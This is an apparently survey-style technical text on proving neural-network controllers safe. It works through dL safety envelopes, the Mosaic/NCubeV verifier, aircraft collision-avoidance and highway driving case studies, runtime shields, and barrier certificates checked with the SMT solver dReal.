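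If the monitor rejects an action, a fallback controller can replace it before it reaches the brakes or engine. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the invariant still holds after this replacement. They also extend the monitors to sensors and actuators with bounded errors. Prebet and colleagues explain that a system can instead choose the network's most preferred action among those that pass, which interferes less with the network. Both approaches need an onboard check and at least one permitted action at all times. VerSAILLE applies the same formula before deployment to prove that the network will never need correcting.

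### The soundness theorem

Suppose someone has proved the safety claim

φ → [(envelope; plant)∗] ψ,

where φ describes the initial states and ψ the safe ones. Let I be its inductive invariant, M the controller monitor and g the network. VerSAILLE asks a network verifier to find an input for which

I ∧ ¬M

is true when the outputs are those of g. Such an input is a state in the invariant where the network takes an action that the monitor rejects. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier reports that no such input exists, then

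φ → [(g; plant)∗] ψ

is valid. The loop with the actual network is then safe for unlimited time.

The proof has to represent the network inside dL. Teuber and colleagues define a hybrid program that assigns arbitrary values to the network's outputs, then discards every run in which those values differ from what the network computes. They call this program a nondeterministic mirror and show that one exists for every feed-forward network with the usual activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The argument relies only on the mirror's existence, so nobody has to write it out or load it into KeYmaera X.

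The loop's safety then follows by induction. The loop starts in I. Whenever it is in I, the verifier's result guarantees that the network's action satisfies M, so the envelope allows that action. The existing proof then shows that the resulting motion is safe and ends in I again.

Networks usually learn from a limited range of inputs, and few would pass the check on all real numbers, so the theorem allows limits on each variable. In the cruise-control study, the gap runs from 0 to 100 and the relative speed from −200 to 200. The model tests these limits after each motion and discards any run that exceeds them. The guarantee therefore applies only while the loop stays within the limits, which an engineer who relies on the guarantee should check separately.

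### The one-neuron car, twice

The car's network computes v = −1.5 max(0, p − 1), and the car holds each velocity for one second, so T = 1. With the invariant p > 0 and the monitor above, the query is

p > 0 ∧ p + v ≤ 0.

The network has two branches. When p is at most 1, the velocity is zero and the position stays at p, so the query requires both p > 0 and p ≤ 0, which is impossible. When p is above 1, the next position is 1.5 − 0.5p, which is zero or less when p is at least 3. The verifier therefore reports that the query is satisfiable and returns a state such as p = 3.

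The loop may still be safe from some initial sets of interest. From the initial set [1, 2.9], the car never gets to 3, and the proof fails only because the invariant p > 0 includes states that the loop cannot reach. A sensible next step is to run the loop from the reported state and check whether the loop can reach that state from the initial set. If it can, the engineer has a real counterexample. Otherwise, the invariant may be too large or the envelope too strict.

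Here the remedy is to remove the bad states and use 0 < p < 3 as the invariant. The old envelope no longer works, because it permits a car at 2 to drive away from the obstacle at a velocity of 5, which would take it out of the new invariant. The new envelope therefore has to keep the next position inside the interval:

0 < p + Tv < 3.

The proof in dL is almost the same as before. The positions p and p + Tv both lie between 0 and 3, and so does every position p + vt between them. ModelPlex gives the monitor 0 < p + v⁺ < 3, and the new query is

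0 < p < 3 ∧ (p + v ≤ 0 ∨ p + v ≥ 3).

For p at most 1, the car stays where it is, so its next position is between 0 and 1. For p between 1 and 3, its next position is 1.5 − 0.5p, which is also between 0 and 1. The query therefore has no solution, and by the theorem, the car is safe for unlimited time from every start between 0 and 3. No larger interval would work, because the car crashes if it starts at 3.

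Unlike the earlier proof by interval arithmetic, this one needs no splitting beyond the network's two branches. But someone had to supply the number 3, which the backward analysis described earlier would have found.

The query also contains information that open-loop properties normally lack. For the half-second version of the car, T is 0.5 and the original query becomes p > 0 ∧ p + 0.5v ≤ 0. This query has no solution, so the invariant p > 0 is enough.

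### Why ordinary network verifiers are not enough

Almost any modern network verifier could answer the car's queries, because their constraints are all linear. But more realistic plants lead to polynomial constraints. The cruise-control query, for example, contains the square of the closing speed, and it can nest "and", "or" and "not" in any way. Standard tools accept only linear constraints in a fixed layout, with one list of conditions on the inputs and a set of alternatives for the outputs.

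Replacing the curved boundary of the invariant with straight lines is unsatisfactory. Teuber and colleagues tried this when using the reachability tool NNV to prove that no cruise-control trajectory leaves the invariant. A set of straight-edged pieces slightly larger than the invariant always contains states from which some trajectory leaves, so the proof fails even for a good network. A slightly smaller set omits the states near the edge, where the network is most likely to choose a wrong action. With one choice of settings, a network known to cause crashes passed the NNV check.

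Mosaic is their algorithm for answering the original polynomial query exactly. Their tool NCubeV (also written N³V) implements it for ReLU networks. The algorithm has four stages:

1. Add linear approximations of the polynomial constraints to the query.
2. Split the query into non-overlapping input regions.
3. In each region, use a linear verifier to list every piece of the input space where the linear version of the query might be satisfied.
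4. Check each of these pieces against the original polynomials.

### Adding linear bounds

In the first stage, Mosaic adds linear constraints to the query without removing the polynomial ones. For example, with B = 100 and closing speeds from 0 to 100, a crude linear substitute for the condition p ≥ s²/(2B) requires p ≥ 50 for speeds above 50 and p ≥ 12.5 for speeds up to 50. Any state in this range that meets the substitute also meets the true condition, so Mosaic can add that implication without changing which states satisfy the query. A second set of linear constraints bounds each polynomial condition from the other side.

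Mosaic builds these bounds once for the entire query. If it approximated each region separately, the regions on either side of a curve would both include the strip around it, and the verifier would analyse that strip twice. With many curves, the duplication could grow exponentially.

### Splitting by input region

Programs that solve large logical formulas usually assign true or false to each constraint, then use a specialised solver to check whether that combination is possible. This is inefficient with network verifiers because several combinations often share the same input region and differ only in which outputs they forbid. The verifier would have to analyse the network on the same region for each combination.

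Mosaic first fixes the conditions on the inputs, which define a region, and then collects all forbidden outputs for that region into a single query. Teuber and colleagues call these regions azulejos, after the Portuguese wall tiles. In their illustration, seven forbidden regions lie above three input regions, so Mosaic produces three queries instead of seven. They prove that the azulejos never overlap and that the queries together are equivalent to the original query.

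The next table shows the effect on three problems. The aircraft rows come from a collision avoidance system that takes its previous advisory into account.

| Problem | Logically possible combinations | One query per feasible combination | Queries with Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Aircraft, previous advisory "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| Aircraft, previous advisory "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

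The drop from 39 trillion to 19,000 is less dramatic than it looks, because the larger figure is an upper limit on what a simple rewriting of the formula could produce, and most of those combinations are arithmetically impossible. Grouping by input region reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 3.5 to 6 compared with running one query for each feasible combination.

### Regions where the network is affine

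The linear verifier doesn't use the polynomial constraints, so some of the violations it finds are spurious. With the crude bound above, it might report a violation at a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 40. Full braking from that speed needs a distance of 8, so the state is outside the invariant and the network's action there is irrelevant.

A region can contain infinitely many points like this one, so Mosaic can't check them one by one and uses the structure of the network instead. At any input, each ReLU is either on or off. Inputs with the same on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, and inside it the network is affine, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The two branches of the one-neuron car are the simplest example. A network has finitely many such regions, and the verifier nnenum can list every region where the linear query might be satisfied.

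For each listed region, Mosaic replaces the network with its affine formula and passes the polynomial constraints to an SMT solver. The resulting problem has one variable per network input (two for cruise control), regardless of how many neurons the network has. Any solution the solver finds is a real violation of the query. If none exists, Mosaic discards the region and continues.

The method is complete because no stage drops a real solution or adds a false one. The added bounds don't change the query, the tiles cover all of it, nnenum lists every suspicious region, and the final check uses the original polynomials. Every check ends because real arithmetic with polynomials is decidable. Teuber and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns "unsafe" exactly when some input in the given range satisfies the query. The result applies to piecewise linear networks and exact arithmetic. A deployed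 network rounds its numbers, and a later section deals with this difference.

Mosaic is complete for a given query, meaning that it always determines whether the network obeys a particular envelope within a particular invariant. It can't determine whether another envelope or invariant would have led to a proof that the loop is safe, as the car's first query shows. Time limits can also weaken the result. In a study of airship steering, Teuber and colleagues limited the SMT solver to 4 seconds per region, so some of the regions the tool returned were only potentially unsafe.

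### What the check costs

For a query with m constraints on a network with n ReLUs and d inputs, the worst-case running time is of the order of

2^(m + n + 2^d).

A standard procedure for polynomial arithmetic would take time on the order of 2^(m + 2^(n+d)) to solve the whole problem, including the network. For a cruise-control network with 128 ReLUs and 2 inputs, n + 2^d is 132, whereas 2^(n+d) is about 10³⁹. The number of inputs has by far the strongest effect on the bound, so the approach suits controllers that take a few physical quantities as input, not those that take camera images.

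Tests on two cruise-control networks with 256 ReLUs each show a similar gap. NCubeV settled the queries in 87 and 124 seconds on a laptop processor. Teuber and colleagues gave the complete problems to six general-purpose solvers, and none solved them. Three were still running after 12 hours, one ran out of memory, and two returned "unknown".

The linear bounds save time, but making them finer doesn't always help. On one of these networks, NCubeV took 228 seconds without any bounds and discarded 5,658 spurious regions. With coarse bounds, it took 87 seconds and discarded 1,889. With the next finer setting, it took 300 seconds and discarded 5,604. Teuber and colleagues suspect that finer bounds create more queries, and that a later simplification step sometimes leaves the finer bounds looser than the coarse ones.

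The largest networks they verified have 270 ReLUs. That is small by machine learning standards, but the check covers the network's full input range, whereas tools that handle far larger networks typically examine only a tiny neighbourhood of one input. Proving that a query has no solution often takes less time than listing all the regions where it has one. Running time can still grow exponentially with network size, so Prebet and colleagues reduced their second highway controller to two layers of 16 neurons.

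### What a person has to supply

The network check runs automatically once the query exists, and most of the human work goes into the plant model, the envelope and the invariant. If the envelope allows too little, no useful network will stay within it. An envelope that allowed only full braking would be very easy to prove safe, but a car that stayed within it could never drive anywhere. Prebet and colleagues therefore recommend making an envelope as general as the proof allows.

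Their own envelope for highway driving gives an idea of the work involved. The car in front may brake at any moment, and the following car can be sure of only a minimum braking force. When the following car is behind, the envelope distinguishes three situations:

- If the car is braking at least as hard as the guaranteed minimum, the envelope compares where the two cars would stop, using only that minimum for the following car.
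- If it is braking more gently but will stop before the next decision, the envelope uses the position where it will actually stop.
- Otherwise the envelope adds the distance the car may cover before the next decision, and assumes that it brakes with the guaranteed minimum from then on.

To form the invariant, Prebet and colleagues replace T in these conditions with the time remaining until the next decision, since less than T seconds remain partway through a control interval. With this invariant, KeYmaera X proved the envelope safe in under 15 seconds, using about 21,000 proof steps. Finding the conditions takes much more effort than running the proof.

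The result needs more work before a verifier can use it. The highway network outputs three scores rather than an acceleration, and surrounding software brakes, coasts or accelerates according to the highest. Prebet and colleagues extended the envelope to include this choice and proved that the extension permits nothing the original did not. The monitor also included clocks and accelerations that are not inputs of the network, so they wrote a simpler query and proved it equivalent under stated assumptions. That proof took 105 seconds, the longest of the eight they report.

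Control theorists have worked out safe conditions for many plants, so engineers don't always have to derive an envelope from scratch. Teuber and colleagues, for example, took both the envelope and the invariant for their aircraft study from earlier work. The tool CESAR can construct some envelopes from a partial model that leaves the conditions blank. Extracting an envelope from a trained network is harder, and Mitsch lists it as an open challenge. When nobody can write down a suitable invariant, a program can try to learn one, which is the approach behind barrier certificates.

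## What the proof attempts found in aircraft and car control

In the aircraft study, Teuber and colleagues checked VerticalCAS, a set of networks that tell a pilot when to climb or descend, and found most of them unsafe. They didn't have to prove an envelope and an invariant first, because they used ones that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved in dL.

### Eight networks for climbing and descending

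Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. To prevent this, the system issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 ft/min". The system uses the previous advisory to choose which neural network to run. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 45 neurons and one output per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the highest output.

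The check covered the full range of inputs for an intruder in level flight: relative altitudes of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second for the pilot's own aircraft, and 6 to 40 seconds until the two aircraft meet. An advisory leaves the pilot some freedom. For example, "Do not climb" requires a vertical speed of zero or below and an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches it. The dL model includes both limits.

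| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | none |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
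| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

"Safe" means that no advisory from this network leads to a collision if the encounter starts inside the invariant. The two safe results don't make the whole system safe, however, because if the "do not climb" network advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min, the next advisory comes from a different network, which is unsafe.

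The "do not climb" proof needed Mosaic's exact final check. An aircraft that accelerates steadily follows a curved path, so the boundary between safe and unsafe altitudes is also curved, and straight-line bounds leave thin gaps along it. Every violation that the linear verifier reported there was spurious. Without the exact check, the result would have been "unknown", even though the network satisfies the envelope.

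In one unsafe case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min or more, and a near mid-air collision follows 6 seconds later. In another, the previous advisory was to strengthen the descent to at least 2,500 ft/min, and the network causes a collision by repeating it.

The number of regions does not measure how dangerous a network is, because a region counts if even one state in it breaks the envelope's rule, and real encounters may never pass through it. The full list helps with retraining or designing a backup, but listing every region took 27.7 hours, while finding one counterexample for each of the six unsafe networks took 3.4 hours in total.

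### What the aircraft proof leaves out

Teuber and colleagues excluded the advisory "clear of conflict" from the check, as Jeannin and colleagues had done. This advisory places no limit on the pilot, and the system gives it when no manoeuvre seems necessary. A network that gave "clear of conflict" in every state would therefore pass the check. The two proofs show that the networks' active instructions are safe, but not that the networks give an instruction whenever one is needed.

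The proofs also cover only intruders in level flight. In a partial check with climbing and descending intruders, Teuber and colleagues found collisions for both of the networks they had proved safe. For instance, after "do not climb", one network advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min that ends in a near mid-air collision. In these examples, the advised vertical speed is measured relative to the intruder. The advisory could instead mean absolute vertical speed, which is the same when the intruder flies level.

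### An airship that never crashed in testing

Teuber and colleagues also trained their own controller to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. They took the safety conditions from an earlier analysis that treats the wind as an opponent in a game, rewrote them in dL and proved them. After 1.4 million training steps, the controller flew the airship for 30,000 steps without a crash, and they expected it to be safe or nearly safe.

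The network check took 4.1 hours and flagged potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. In 72 regions, the solver confirmed a violation with a concrete example. Because the solver had a time limit, some of the other flagged regions may be harmless.

The test flights missed the problem because the simulator drew each gust uniformly at random, and the airship crashes only after particular sequences of gusts. Suppose a crash requires ten gusts in a row from the worst tenth of the permitted range. Independent draws produce this once in ten billion attempts, so 30,000 steps would almost certainly miss it. The proof has to cover every permitted sequence. This caution is reasonable because real gusts are rarely independent, and a wind that is pushing the airship towards an obstacle will often still be doing so a moment later.

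### From the highway model to a network with three actions

Prebet and colleagues worked on a public challenge from the 2025 ABZ conference, whose organisers supplied a written specification, a highway simulator called highway-env and trained networks. The dL model has two cars in one lane. If the controller picks an acceleration outside the envelope, a fallback takes over and increases the gap by braking if the controlled car is behind or accelerating if it is ahead.

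When the controlled car is ahead, the danger is that the car behind accelerates. Prebet and colleagues reduced this to the braking problem by viewing both cars as an observer driving at the speed limit would. To that observer, the cars appear to move backwards, and accelerating to the speed limit looks like coming to a stop. They used KeYmaera X to prove both cases for unlimited time and any car length, speed limit and reaction time. The proofs exclude starting states from which a crash is already unavoidable.

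Prebet and colleagues extended the envelope to the network's three actions. In this version, "brake" means any deceleration between the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, and "idle" means zero acceleration. If two outputs tie, the car takes the slower action. Three short proofs, which took about 8 seconds of computing in total, show that the safety result for the original model also holds for the extended one.

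The network also receives the positions and speeds of up to three more cars, which the dL model doesn't include. Prebet and colleagues therefore assume that each car is slower than the one in front of it. This strong assumption excludes a traffic jam ahead, where each car is faster than the one in front of it.

### A "brake" action that speeds the car up

The networks supplied with the challenge could not be checked against this model because their actions meant something different in the simulator. In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's configuration it lowered a target speed by 5, and a separate low-level controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was driving at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" changed the target to 15 and the car accelerated.

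A safety proof for the written specification does not apply to such a car. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by manually inspecting the supplied networks. They treated the specification as correct, switched the simulator to direct acceleration commands and trained new networks. They acknowledge that in other projects the model might be wrong instead, or there may be no document that shows which is right.

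Even the corrected setup is easy to get wrong. The simulator takes the acceleration range as a pair of numbers. If an engineer enters a list of three accelerations instead, it spaces the actions between the first two without giving an error. With −5, 0 and 5, the car could brake hard, brake gently or coast, but never accelerate.

### What the highway crash counts measure

Neither of the two new networks passed the check. The first came from the simulator's standard training, in which the front car follows a model of normal traffic and rarely brakes hard. For the second, Prebet and colleagues made emergency braking common by giving a car a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. They also drew 80% of the starting states from the invariant, used a smaller network, and assumed that the controlled car can always brake at full force.

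| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found, normal front car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 randomly chosen starts, braking front car | 996 | 0 |

The two rows labelled "crashes found" come from simulations that started in states where the network's action breaks the safety rule, so they do not measure how often the car would crash in traffic. Prebet and colleagues took these states from NCubeV, which supplies a representative state from each counterexample region. The car often avoided a crash anyway, because the rule accounts for the worst the front car could do and the simulated front car usually did something milder. If each region supplied one run, the first network crashed in about 4% of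 runs behind a normal driver and 24% behind a braking one.

The second network has higher counts, but its check covered different traffic and assumed stronger brakes, so the counts don't show that it is worse. It did far better in random tests, but a thousand safe runs only bound the crash probability at 0.30% under the distribution that produced the starting states. The verifier found thousands of starting states that those tests could not reach and from which the car does crash.

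Some of the crashes came from the simulator. In 181 of the second network's cases with a normal front car, and 40 with a braking one, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which contradicted the dL proof. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's forward Euler steps. With 100 steps per second instead of 10, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but in almost all cases the car still crashed under the network's control. A proved fallback is thus a useful test of a simulator, because if the fallback fails from a state where the proof guarantees success, the simulator and the model must differ.

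### Retraining and narrowing the claim

Retraining worked much better in the cruise-control study. The larger of Teuber and colleagues' two original networks produced unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions caused crashes. One unsafe action occurred at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, where full braking would have needed a distance of only 3.1.

Teuber and colleagues trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, the network was safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with a closing speed of at most 2. They excluded these states from the claim and proposed a backup controller that makes an emergency stop in them. The network check certifies the rest of the invariant for a trip of any length.

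The highway training made dangerous situations more common but did not start from the regions the verifier had found, which may partly explain the poorer result. The highway network also has many more inputs, so correcting its behaviour in one situation leaves more situations where it can still make mistakes. This explanation is a guess, because neither study compares the two ways of retraining on the same network.

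### Correcting the network while it runs

When retraining doesn't make a network safe, the envelope can still make it usable. Prebet and colleagues tested two ways to do this on their first highway network. A monitor replaces a forbidden action with the fallback, while a shield picks the permitted action that the network ranks highest.

When the front car braked hard and the controlled car was limited to its guaranteed minimum braking, the controlled car crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs under the unprotected network. With either a shield or a monitor, it never crashed. Both raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47, close to the 17.63 that the unprotected network earned in normal traffic. The shield interfered slightly less, since the car idled in 6.3% of time steps under the shield but never under the monitor.

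All these runs started inside the invariant, where a safe action is known to exist. The shield normally checks that the surroundings behave as the dL model predicts and stops intervening if they don't. The simulator differed from the model so often that this check would have disabled the shield in most states, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the state was inside the invariant. They also had to widen the speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The measured benefit is large, but with the full environment check, the shield could have been off when it was needed.

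A program can also compute a shield. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports shields that make a highway car keep a distance of 20 metres indefinitely. Computation times ranged from 0.1 seconds for two lanes and a fixed speed to 50 seconds for three lanes and a variable speed. Between these two cases, the size of the shield grew from 358 to 232,216. A hand-proved envelope avoids this growth because it is a formula.

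### Shields that relax as they learn

A shield based on worst-case assumptions can make a controller too cautious. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the shield permit more actions as the controller learns about its surroundings. The dL proof treats an unknown quantity, such as the slope of a railway track, as a parameter with a known bound. Measurements tighten the bound while the system runs, and the proof already covers every value the bound may take.

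A train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres to stop if it can count on a deceleration of only 0.5 metres per second squared. If measurements show that it can decelerate at 0.8 or more, it needs at most 250 metres, and the shield can let it keep its speed for another 150 metres.

Sensor noise can make a bound wrong, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The designer sets a limit on the probability of error, and each new estimate uses up part of it. In the collision-avoidance study, the limit was one in ten million per encounter. The controller in that study does not know whether the intruder also follows collision-avoidance rules, so the shield at first treats the intruder as hostile and permits gentler manoeuvres once observations show that it is cooperating.

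| Controller | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 987 | 25 | 6.7 |
| Adaptive shield | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Fixed shield | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

The adaptive shield barely reduced performance, while the fixed one reduced the return by about a third. Feng and colleagues also shielded the controller during training, which added at most 15% to the training time across their four case studies. Shielding during training would matter for a physical system, where each of those 987 crashes would be real. All four studies are simulations, though, and each needed an expert to design the parameters and prove the envelope.

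### Overriding a network from its original table

Engineers can also correct a collision-avoidance network against the lookup table it compresses, which is too large for current aircraft computers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this without an envelope by running each network on every point of the table's grid, which has about 4 million points for each vertical-avoidance network. Wherever the network's advisory differs from the table's, they store the table's advisory in a small exception list. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

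In the best designs, the networks reproduce at least 97% of the table. The combined system gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point, and it is more than ten times smaller than the full table for vertical avoidance and almost a thousand times smaller for horizontal avoidance.

That guarantee covers only the grid points, and aircraft also fly between them. An earlier design checked whole boxes of states, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and for encounters with no time left. A network that matches the table can also still lead to a collision, because the table itself can be wrong. Jeannin and colleagues found unsafe advisories in the original proposal for ACAS X, the system these networks imitate. An exception list would preserve any such error, whereas a check against a proved envelope would reveal it.

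## Barrier certificates checked by automated solvers

When nobody can write down an envelope or an invariant, a program can guess an invariant and an automated solver can try to prove it. The guess is usually expressed as a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. The proposed invariant is the set of states where B is zero or negative. The solver has to reason about the network and the plant together in a single query.

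### The conditions

Let F(x) = f(x, N(x)) be one step of the whole loop. In discrete time, B proves safety for unlimited time if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀.
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in U.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

These are the conditions that a loop invariant must meet in dL, written in terms of B. If there are disturbances, the third condition must hold for every permitted one.

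Every safe loop has a barrier certificate. One such B is 0 on all states that the loop can reach from X₀ and 1 on all others. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states as a standard result that a loop is safe if and only if a certificate exists. This equivalence doesn't conflict with the undecidability theorem, because this B may have no formula that anyone could write down or check. The practical problem is to find a B simple enough for a solver to check.

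A continuous-time loop has no next step, so the third condition instead constrains the rate at which B changes. If dx/dt = F(x), this rate is ∇B(x)·F(x), where ∇B is the gradient of B. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues require the rate to be negative wherever B(x) = 0, so a trajectory that reaches the boundary of the invariant turns back inside.

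This strict version rules out some safe loops. Take the one-neuron car with a network that reads the position continuously. Any differentiable B that is positive at 0 and at most zero at 1 must equal zero somewhere between them. The car stands still there, so B's rate of change is zero rather than negative, and no certificate of this kind exists. A looser condition requires

∇B(x)·F(x) ≤ −αB(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0,

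for some positive constant α. B may now rise inside the invariant, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The continuous car meets this condition with α = 1 and B(p) = (p − 1.48)² − 1.44².

### A learner and a checker

The search for B usually alternates between fitting and checking, a procedure known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Sample states and run the loop from each of them.
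2. Fit a candidate B that meets the conditions on the sampled data.
3. Ask a solver for any state in the domain that breaks a condition.
4. If the solver proves that there is no such state, B is a barrier certificate. Otherwise, add the state and its trajectory to the data and return to step 2.

The fitting method depends on the form of B. If B is a polynomial with unknown coefficients, its value at a given state is linear in those coefficients, so linear programming can often find them. If B is a neural network, gradient descent reduces a penalty for each violation. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the penalty for the first condition is the average of max(0, B(s) + η) over the samples s in X₀. The small margin η pushes B below zero at the samples, so the states between them are more likely to pass too.

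The fitting step doesn't need its own guarantee, because the solver checks the entire domain. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes the procedure as sound but not complete, since the loop of fitting and checking may never end.

### Two certificates for the car

For the original car, which holds each velocity for one second, take the initial set [1, 2.9] and suppose the learner proposes

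B(p) = (p − 1.5)² − 1.45².

The proposed invariant is [0.05, 2.95]. It contains the initial set and excludes every p ≤ 0, so the first two conditions hold. The solver then looks for a state with B(p) ≤ 0 and B(F(p)) > 0 and finds p = 2.95. The next position is 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.95 = 0.025, which is outside the proposed invariant.

The candidate fails, but the car does not crash. It stops at 0.025 and stays there. A car that starts in [1, 2.9] can also never be at 2.95, because every position after the first second is at most 1. The solver has refuted the certificate without finding a fault in the loop. As with a failed envelope check, an engineer should find out whether the loop can reach the counterexample state before changing the controller.

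The learner can now try

B(p) = (p − 1.48)² − 1.44²,

which proposes the invariant [0.04, 2.92]. From 2.92 the car moves to exactly 0.04. Every other start above 1 leads to a point between 0.04 and 1, and a car at or below 1 doesn't move. All three conditions hold, and the car is safe for unlimited time.

The form of the candidate matters as much as the data. With centre c and radius r, the third condition requires r ≥ 3c − 3, while excluding the obstacle requires r < c. At c = 1.5, no radius satisfies both, since r would have to be at least 1.5 and also less than 1.5. A learner that could change only the radius would collect counterexamples forever, although reducing the centre to 1.48 would allow a radius that satisfies both conditions.

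### What the solver decides

An SMT solver determines whether some assignment of values makes a formula true. To check a certificate, one gives the solver the negation of each condition. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no state violates that condition. For the car, the formulas contain only polynomials and a maximum, so an exact procedure can decide whether they are satisfiable.

Many plants and networks also involve sines, exponentials or tanh, and no algorithm can decide every formula over the reals that contains the sine function. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, get around this by allowing a numerical tolerance δ. For variables with bounded ranges, their procedure always ends with one of two answers:

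- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the formula has a solution once each constraint is relaxed by up to δ.

The solver dReal implements this idea. It divides the domain into boxes, uses interval arithmetic to discard boxes that cannot contain a solution, and splits the rest. When dReal checks a barrier certificate, an "unsatisfiable" answer proves that the certificate's conditions hold exactly, whereas a "δ-satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm caused by the tolerance.

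The car's second certificate shows how such a false alarm arises. B is exactly zero at p = 0.04, and it stays zero after the step because the car stands still there. The exact formula B(p) ≤ 0 ∧ B(F(p)) > 0 has no solution, but the relaxed one does, and dReal may report it. The same happens at p = 2.92. A smaller δ doesn't help, because the condition holds with no margin at these points.

Two changes remove the problem. The car doesn't move at positions up to 1, so a person can check those by hand and use the solver only for positions from 1 upward. The second change is to increase the radius from 1.44 to 1.45, which gives the invariant [0.03, 2.93]. From the top end of this interval, the car moves to 0.035, where B is −0.0145. With δ = 0.001, dReal must now return "unsatisfiable".

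The solver could also do the entire search, by determining whether some choice of coefficients satisfies the conditions in all states. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the tolerance-based approach to such questions. Wooding and colleagues think it takes less computation to train a candidate first and use the solver only to check it.

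The solver also needs equations for the loop, which an engineer may not have. Wooding and colleagues reconstruct them from a single recorded trajectory. They assume that the next state is a weighted sum of known terms, such as x₁² or sin x₂, with unknown weights. A noise-free recording with at least as many suitably varied samples as terms determines the weights exactly. The list must include every term that affects the motion, so "unknown dynamics" in their title means that only the weights are unknown.

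### Looking more than one step ahead

The car's first candidate failed because of a state that leaves the proposed invariant in one step. K-induction weakens the third condition by using several consecutive states. For K = 2, in the form that Alavi and colleagues use, the requirements on the steps are:

- From every start in X₀, B is at most zero in the first two states.
- If B is at most zero in two consecutive states, it is at most zero in the next one.

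The first candidate, (p − 1.5)² − 1.45², passes this test. A car that starts in [1, 2.9] moves to a position from 0.05 to 1, where B is at most zero. After any step the car is at 1 or below and stands still, so the third state equals the second. The state 2.95 no longer matters, because its successor has a positive B. In effect, the proof uses the smaller invariant [0.05, 2.9] without needing a formula for it.

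Wooding and colleagues use another version, whose conventional condition requires B never to increase. This is stricter than keeping B at or below zero. The car's second certificate would fail it, because B rises from −2.07 to −1.56 when the car moves from 1.48 to 0.76. They then relax the condition so that B can rise by up to ε in one step, but if B ≤ 0 in some state, then k steps later B must be no higher than it was in that state. Within those k steps B can reach (k − 1)ε, so B must exceed that value in every unsafe state. With k = 3 and ε = 0.1, that value is 0.2.

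A simpler certificate may then be enough, but each query contains k steps of the loop and therefore k copies of the controller. The solver's computation grows in the same way as that of a reachability tool that analyses several steps symbolically.

### Early results with simulation and dReal

Tuncali and colleagues tested the basic procedure in 2018 on a car that follows a straight path at constant speed. The two state variables were the car's distance from the path and its error in direction. The controller had one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons with tanh activations. The car started within 1 unit of the path and had to stay within 5 units of it without turning almost sideways.

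The method fitted a quadratic function W to simulated trajectories by linear programming, requiring W to decrease along each one. The solver dReal then searched for a state outside the initial set X₀ where W did not decrease. Each such state became the start of a new simulation, and W was fitted again. Once dReal found no such state, the method searched for a level ℓ such that B = W − ℓ separated X₀ from the unsafe set, and dReal confirmed the separation.

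The procedure needed at most three rounds on average, and dReal took up most of the running time. The mean total time was 35 seconds with 100 neurons, 746 seconds with 300 and 153 seconds with 1,000. These times mainly show that dReal's running time is hard to predict from the size of the controller, although Tuncali and colleagues describe them as scaling well. The study also provides little evidence about larger plants, because it used only two state variables and a quadratic certificate.

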